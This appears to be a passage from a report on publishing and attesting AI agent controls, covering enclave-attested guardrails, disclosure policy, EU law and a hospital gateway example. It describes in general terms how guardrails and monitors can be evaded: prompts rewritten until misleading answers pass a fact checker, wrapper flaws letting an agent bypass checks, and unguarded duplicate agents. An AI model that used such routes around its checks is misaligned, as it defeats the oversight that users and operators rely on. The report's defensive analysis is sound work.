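The reported average increase is 34%, which matches the average of the two chat tasks, but the average across all four tasks is 30%. Producing the signed statement takes another tenth of a second, and checking it takes about five thousandths of a second. A person chatting with a bot would hardly notice these delays, except in the fact check, which is slow even on an ordinary server. The delays would add up for an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls for one request.

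The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that could run the same agent. That is about 18.5 times as much, or roughly $138 instead of $7.50 for 30 days. The enclave needs a larger machine because it has to keep the guardrail's whole software environment in memory. A company could easily afford this, but the price might put off a hobbyist with one bot.

The guardrail itself performed poorly. Llama Guard 3, the learned detector that checked chat safety, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed content and false alarms, was 0.56 out of a possible 1. A user could therefore receive a valid proof that the guardrail had run on a response, even though it had failed to flag that response as unsafe.

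Llama Guard also ran outside the enclave. The wrapper sent it text through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models. The hash covers only the code that sends the request, so users still can't verify which model the detector's host ran. Permission rules would suit the method better because they are small enough to run entirely inside the enclave. The tests covered chat safety and factual accuracy but didn't measure how well any guardrail blocked harmful tool calls.

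*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) runs the models in protected hardware too, using Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100 chip. It is for regulators who want to test an agent before its release. A planning model lists the tool calls that a task should need, and a monitor blocks any call that departs from the list. The monitor records each decision in a chain of hashes, so later deletions can be detected. Attestation adds less than 1% to the running time. This figure isn't comparable with the 34%, which measures the delay from working inside the enclave.

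KNOX applies new operating-system restrictions for each task, but the hardware's statement directly covers only the system as it started. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that the statement alone can't show that the restrictions were in force, and they leave fixing this to later work. The statement may also fail to cover an operator's private policy if the policy loads after the hardware has computed the hash. Adding a hash of the policy to the statement would show that the policy was the version an auditor had approved, without revealing its rules.

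### Proof that a control ran and proof of safety

The hardware could attest a closed guardrail just as easily, but users wouldn't know what code the matching hash represented. Jin and colleagues reject having an auditor read the closed code and vouch for it, because agents work across many platforms and no single auditor has everyone's trust. With open code, users can inspect the guardrail themselves or choose whose review to believe. The researchers expect most casual users to rely on the community's judgment of which guardrails are good.

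They concede that this openness also helps a dishonest developer, who can test ways around the public guardrail. ALICE could no longer switch off its fact checker, but it could rewrite the assistant's secret instructions until misleading answers passed the check, and every answer would still come with a valid proof.

Keeping the guardrail private would do little to prevent this, because developers who run their own copy could still test it freely. The greater risk may come from outsiders. They can already test a downloaded detector without limit, but they normally can't be sure that the live service uses the same one unless it provides an attestation.

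A flaw in the wrapper could also let the agent bypass the guardrail without changing the hash, for example by running its own commands inside the enclave. Jin and colleagues suggest restricting the private part of the agent to text instructions that can't execute. A coding agent has to run commands, so its developer would need to have the wrapper check each command before running it on a separate machine.

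The proof also covers only the responses that come with it. An operator could run a second copy of the agent with the same accounts and no guardrail. Someone chatting with the agent can insist on a proof before believing an answer, but if the agent uploads a file or makes a payment, the receiving system would have to refuse any action that came without a proof.

For these reasons Jin and colleagues write that the method should not be "interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". It rules out one kind of false claim, in which a developer advertises a guardrail but doesn't run it. That is useful in a market with many unknown developers, but customers who want a simple yes-or-no check may mistake it for proof of safety.

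### The trust that remains

In these tests, users have to trust AWS to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Jin and colleagues argue that this doesn't add another party to trust, because the developer already uses AWS. The argument is weaker for Amazon's own agent gateway, because Amazon would be vouching for its own code.

KNOX relies on Intel and NVIDIA instead, and its design doesn't cover attacks by anyone with physical access to the machine. But such attacks are practical. *πCreds* (2026) cites work in which researchers extracted the signing key from protected hardware, which makes that hardware's attestations worthless. *Crossroads* (2026) cites other hardware flaws that allowed forged statements. The strength of the proof therefore depends on who owns the machine. An operator that rents a server from Amazon can't normally open it up, but one that runs an agent on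 its own hardware can, even though the proof is meant to constrain the operator.

Buyers and regulators also lack a standard for what an attestation should cover. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) finds no agreed set of evidence for showing which model, software and tool policy handled a task. Two operators could truthfully advertise attested controls even if one had attested only its enforcement engine and the other had also attested its policy and detector.

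## What to publish, to whom and when

A company that publishes its agents' control code has to decide which parts to publish, and it can also decide who sees each part and when. Choosing which parts to publish is similar to choosing which parts a hardware attestation covers.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), Hall, Mundahl and Park examine what AI developers could learn from computer security's long argument about openness. They reject secrecy as a main protection, but they don't think developers have to publish every detail.

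A developer can combine several arrangements that fall between full publication and full secrecy.

| Arrangement | Who can inspect the control | Who can reuse it | What attackers don't get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open engine, private policies | Anyone, except for the operator's own rules | Anyone who writes their own rules | The operator's trusted servers and exceptions |
| Open design, private exploit details | Anyone can study the design, and selected people can study the attacks | Anyone can copy the design, but may have to write the code | Working attacks and detector thresholds |
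| Confidential audit | Chosen auditors, who may see everything | Nobody | Nearly everything, unless an auditor leaks it |
| Delayed release | Anyone, but only an older version | Anyone, but only an older version | The newest code |
| Open code, private fixes | Anyone, except for repairs in preparation | Anyone | Early warning of a flaw that users can't yet repair |

### Private policies

Microsoft already publishes the engine of its Agent Governance Toolkit and leaves each operator to write its own rules. This arrangement keeps most of the benefits of publication. Its main weakness is that the engine can work correctly and still enforce bad rules. Anyone could read LiteLLM's code, but customers couldn't learn from it which operators had left their gateways open with a default master key.

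An operator can make up for some of this by publishing a threat model. According to Hall and colleagues, a threat model should state what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and what it doesn't guarantee. For example, a gateway's operator might promise to block tool calls to unapproved servers, even if planted instructions have misled the agent, as long as all tool traffic passes through the gateway. The operator would also state that the gateway doesn't check shell commands that open their own connections.

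Hall and colleagues find that AI researchers have paid less attention to what their systems don't guarantee. Hall and colleagues want descriptions of these limits to be complete enough that someone who thinks of a new threat can tell whether the system covers it. Admitting a gap gives attackers some help, but they could find it anyway if the engine is open, and a customer who doesn't know about it may go without a sandbox.

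### Private exploit details

In *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at Red Hat, a company that sells open-source software, propose a different division. They would publish a system's design, its evaluation methods and a general account of its hazards, but share attack prompts, filter thresholds and ways to bypass the safeguards only through "trusted channels". Their proposal covers system cards, which are documents that describe an AI system, and doesn't require anyone to publish source code.

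Each card would list the system's known hazards and the fixes in each version. Each hazard would have a number, like the CVE number for a security flaw. In one fictional case, a company discovers that its health chatbot is giving users dangerously wrong medical advice. The company assigns the hazard a number, strengthens the model that checks medical questions, changes the chatbot's instructions and publishes a new card. In the public entry, the company describes the general type of failure and lists the parts that changed, but it keeps the full incident report internal.

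This works well if the repair is complete, but repairs to learned detectors rarely are. Attackers can use even a one-line description of what got past the detector to work out which variations to try. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in ordinary security for a system that becomes less useful once people know what it optimises.

Private details are also hard to keep separate. Sidhpurwala and colleagues want to restrict filter thresholds, but they also want software to fill in the cards automatically from sources that include those thresholds. A company that followed both recommendations would need a public card, a restricted card and a reliable way to keep the thresholds out of the public one.

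The company must also decide whom to include in the trusted channels. A long list makes a leak more likely, but a short one will probably leave out small operators that run the same detector.

### Confidential audits

An auditor sees an operator's real policy and logs, and is paid to read the code. Suppose an auditor has a 50% chance of finding a particular flaw and a casual reader has a 2% chance. If the readers work independently, it takes 35 of them to match the auditor. A popular project might get that many readers over several years, but a small control library might not.

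The auditor's conclusion is harder to evaluate than the code would be. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and may decide what the auditor sees and whether the results become public. A customer who learns only that a gateway has "passed an audit" can't tell whether the auditor read the operator's policy, which version of the engine the auditor examined, or how long the audit took. A useful public summary would include the version and parts that the auditor examined and the flaws that remain.

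Most users would depend on someone else's judgment even if all the code were public. Hall and colleagues compare this with civil engineering, where certification and regulation let people trust a bridge without studying its design. They argue that open practices have helped security researchers build similar trust. Confidential audits could also help build trust, but only if outsiders have reasons to trust the auditor. Such audits don't help a small company that needs a control and has no code to start from.

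### Delayed release

A delay before the first release gives the owner time to search the code for vulnerabilities with the AI tools that outsiders will use. The delay is easy to justify if the owner sets a release date and carries out the search. NHS England's open-ended restriction is an example to avoid.

A permanent delay, in which the public always gets a six-month-old version, is harder to justify. If 90% of the current code was already in the old version, attackers can study most of what is running. Researchers may spend weeks on flaws the maker has already fixed. Companies that reuse the public version are worse off still, because they run software with flaws its maker knows about.

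Adding a security repair to the public version immediately might reveal a flaw that the current version shares, so both versions need the repair on the same day. Delaying publication makes more sense for new features than for repairs.

### Coordinated disclosure

If developers keep the code open and prepare only the security fixes in private, they preserve nearly all the benefits of inspection and reuse. This approach relies on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately and publishes the details later. The alternative is full disclosure, in which the finder publishes all the details immediately.

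Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an open-source gateway that 40 companies use.

1. On day 0 the researcher sends the maintainers a private report with the affected version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a proposed date for publication.
2. The maintainers confirm the flaw and write the fix in a private copy of the repository.
3. On day 20 they release the update together with an advisory. The advisory doesn't explain how to attack the old versions.
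4. The companies install the update. If half do so within three days and 90% within two weeks, 20 companies are still exposed on day 23 and four on day 34.
5. On day 50 the researcher publishes the details, so that others can check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

A skilled attacker may find the flaw in the changed code on day 20, before the details are published on day 50. Withholding the details for that extra month mainly hinders less skilled attackers. Fast automatic updates would therefore protect the companies better than a vaguer advisory.

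Researchers disagree about what to do when a maintainer doesn't respond. An essay hosted by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, argues that people who publish flaws and attacks to force a repair often harm the public. This objection is fair when users have no update to install. But the essay also warns vendors not to depend on secrecy, and without some prospect of publication, a maintainer could ignore the report for years. Hall and colleagues describe a widely held view among security specialists that disclosure should happen in stages and eventually be public, but they don't propose a fixed timetable. An agreed publication date, with an extension if the repair is nearly ready, seems reasonable for most controls.

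This process suits learned detectors poorly because the maintainers may never complete step 2. Hall and colleagues advise against simply copying the security field's procedures and applying them to AI. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so a flaw may also affect people whose data helped to train it. A researcher who finds a way past a detector could give its maker some examples and keep others for a retest, as Apollo did with Claude Code. The public report could then give the detector's miss rate before and after retraining without including the examples.

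### Rewards and legal protection

Hall and colleagues cite an early bug bounty from 1991, when the security company RSA began offering prizes to people who found weaknesses in its systems. Many companies now invite such reports from the public.

In Park and Park's model, a bounty can partly replace openness. In the example with two searchers and an entry cost of 2, an honest player's expected payoff was 1.8 from the open system and 0.7 from the closed one. If the closed system's owner raised the honest player's reward for a win from 3 to 5, the expected payoff there would rise to 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and an honest player would gain by switching to the closed system.

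Paying researchers may not be enough if they fear a lawsuit. Testing an agent's controls can look like an attack, since the tester may plant hostile instructions or try to send data out. Hall and colleagues report that the terms of service for many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage such research. They add that developers have targeted AI researchers over their work and told some to remove parts of their findings. Security researchers faced similar hostility in earlier decades and sometimes still do.

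A developer can reduce researchers' fear of legal action by promising in writing not to sue people who follow stated rules. The rules might require researchers to use test accounts and fictional data, and to stop if they reach someone else's files. The promise matters most for controls that run on the company's servers, because researchers can test openly released code on their own machines.

### What standards and laws require

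*Guide to General Server Security*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Scarfone, Jansen and Tracy (2008), advises that security "should not depend on the secrecy of the implementation or its components". The guide doesn't call for publishing source code, and it also recommends several layers of defence, so an operator can follow it and still keep some details private as an extra layer. It excludes specialised security devices such as firewalls, so it applies more directly to the server under a gateway than to the gateway itself.

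The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is more demanding. It regulates how manufacturers of hardware and software products on the EU market handle flaws, but it does not require them to publish their code. Only some of its duties apply in December 2026.

| Manufacturer's duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents to the authorities | 11 September 2026 |
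| Tell affected users about them | 11 September 2026 |
| Publish information about a flaw once an update is available | 11 December 2027 |
| Adopt a coordinated disclosure policy and provide a contact address for reports | 11 December 2027 |
| Report flaws in other people's components to their maintainers, and share any fix | 11 December 2027 |

Under the rules described in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. Severe incidents, as the EU defines them, include those that put malicious code into a product, as happened in the LiteLLM attack. If the incident is in a component, the NCSC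 says the maker of the finished product must also report it after confirming that the product is affected.

These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not directly to the public. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries. EU law thus provides for staged disclosure.

A flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, like the server-name flaw in Anthropic's sandbox, doesn't trigger these reports. The rest of the law applies from December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timeline. Manufacturers will then have to publish a description of each fixed flaw, its severity and the affected product, which should prevent most disputes over missing notices. In justified cases, they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update.

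The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source products intended for commercial use. A foundation that took over Microsoft's toolkit could become one. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, lists a security strategy, vulnerability reporting and cooperation with the authorities among a steward's duties.

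The date when stewards must start reporting is less clear, but December 2027 seems more likely than September 2026. Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024) reproduces the clause on dates, which brings forward Article 14, on manufacturers' reports, and the chapter on assessment bodies. The clause doesn't mention Article 24, which contains the stewards' duties. TechTarget, however, includes stewards in the September 2026 deadline.

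California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concern documents about safeguards, not source code. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish reports about their models, and the larger companies must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer may remove details from these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

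That rule would also work well for a partly open control. An operator could publish its policy without the server names, say that it removed them, and keep the original for an auditor.

The European *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has a chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission says this chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Neither text covers whether the maker of an ordinary gateway should publish its code.

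### A hospital's gateway

Suppose a hospital in an EU country has built a gateway for agents that book appointments, draft letters and request laboratory tests. The agents may send records only to listed laboratories and family doctors, and a clinician must approve any change to a prescription. The hospital has also trained a detector on past letters to recognise when a letter reveals more than the recipient needs. It might divide the gateway as follows.

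| Part | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engine and its tests | Publish, after searching them for flaws | Other hospitals can use and check them |
| Threat model | Publish | Adopters need to know what the gateway doesn't check |
| Policy templates | Publish | The rules work even if attackers know them |
| Server addresses and staff accounts | Show to auditors only | They describe the hospital's network |
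| Detector weights and threshold | Let auditors test them on site | Attackers could practise on a copy |
| Detector tests | Publish some and withhold the rest | The hospital needs unseen cases for retesting |
| Logs | Show selected entries to auditors | They contain patients' data |
| Keys | Share with nobody outside the hospital | Anyone who has them can use them |

Whether to publish the engine is a closer decision than the table suggests. It runs on the hospital's own servers, so keeping it secret would prevent attackers from testing a private copy. Publishing is worth that risk if other hospitals intend to use the engine, because their staff will test it and report faults. The hospital should first ask whether they do. If none is interested, it would probably gain more from paying an auditor than from publishing code that nobody reads.

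The hospital can publish the rule that a clinician must approve prescription changes, leaving the names of the systems blank. It needs to take more care with the emergency exception, which lets a doctor send a patient's record to an unlisted hospital when the patient's life is at risk. An attacker gains little from reading the exception if the doctor must log in to use it and each use is permanently logged. If anyone who knows a certain phrase can use it, the hospital should redesign it, whether or not it publishes the rule.

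Publishing the detector could harm patients even if no attacker used it to get past the gateway. Hall and colleagues warn that releasing even part of a model's weights may expose its training data, in this case real letters. The hospital could instead publish its written criteria for an acceptable letter, and other hospitals could train detectors on their own data. That would be more work for them, and a small clinic might not be able to do it.

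Removing names from the logs wouldn't make them safe to publish. Hall and colleagues recall that AOL and Netflix released supposedly anonymous data about their users, and researchers then identified some of the people in it. The hospital can instead publish monthly totals of blocked and approved actions and let an auditor read selected entries on its premises.

When someone reports a flaw in the engine, the hospital can prepare the fix in private and release it with an advisory to everyone on the same day. It could instead give partner hospitals the update a day or two early, as LiteLLM plans to do for selected users. That might protect more patients, but adopters the hospital doesn't know about would have to wait for the fix.

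The Cyber Resilience Act probably wouldn't make this hospital a manufacturer, because it is giving the code away, not supplying it as part of a business. The hospital might count as a steward if it supported the gateway for years and companies built products on it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for still not exempting organisations that give only incidental support.

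Whatever its legal status, the hospital needs a named owner for the code and staff who can repair it, as the UK's Government Digital Service advises. If it can't promise both, it could offer its engine to an established project whose maintainers can. Otherwise it should share the design and threat model and tell other hospitals not to rely on its code.
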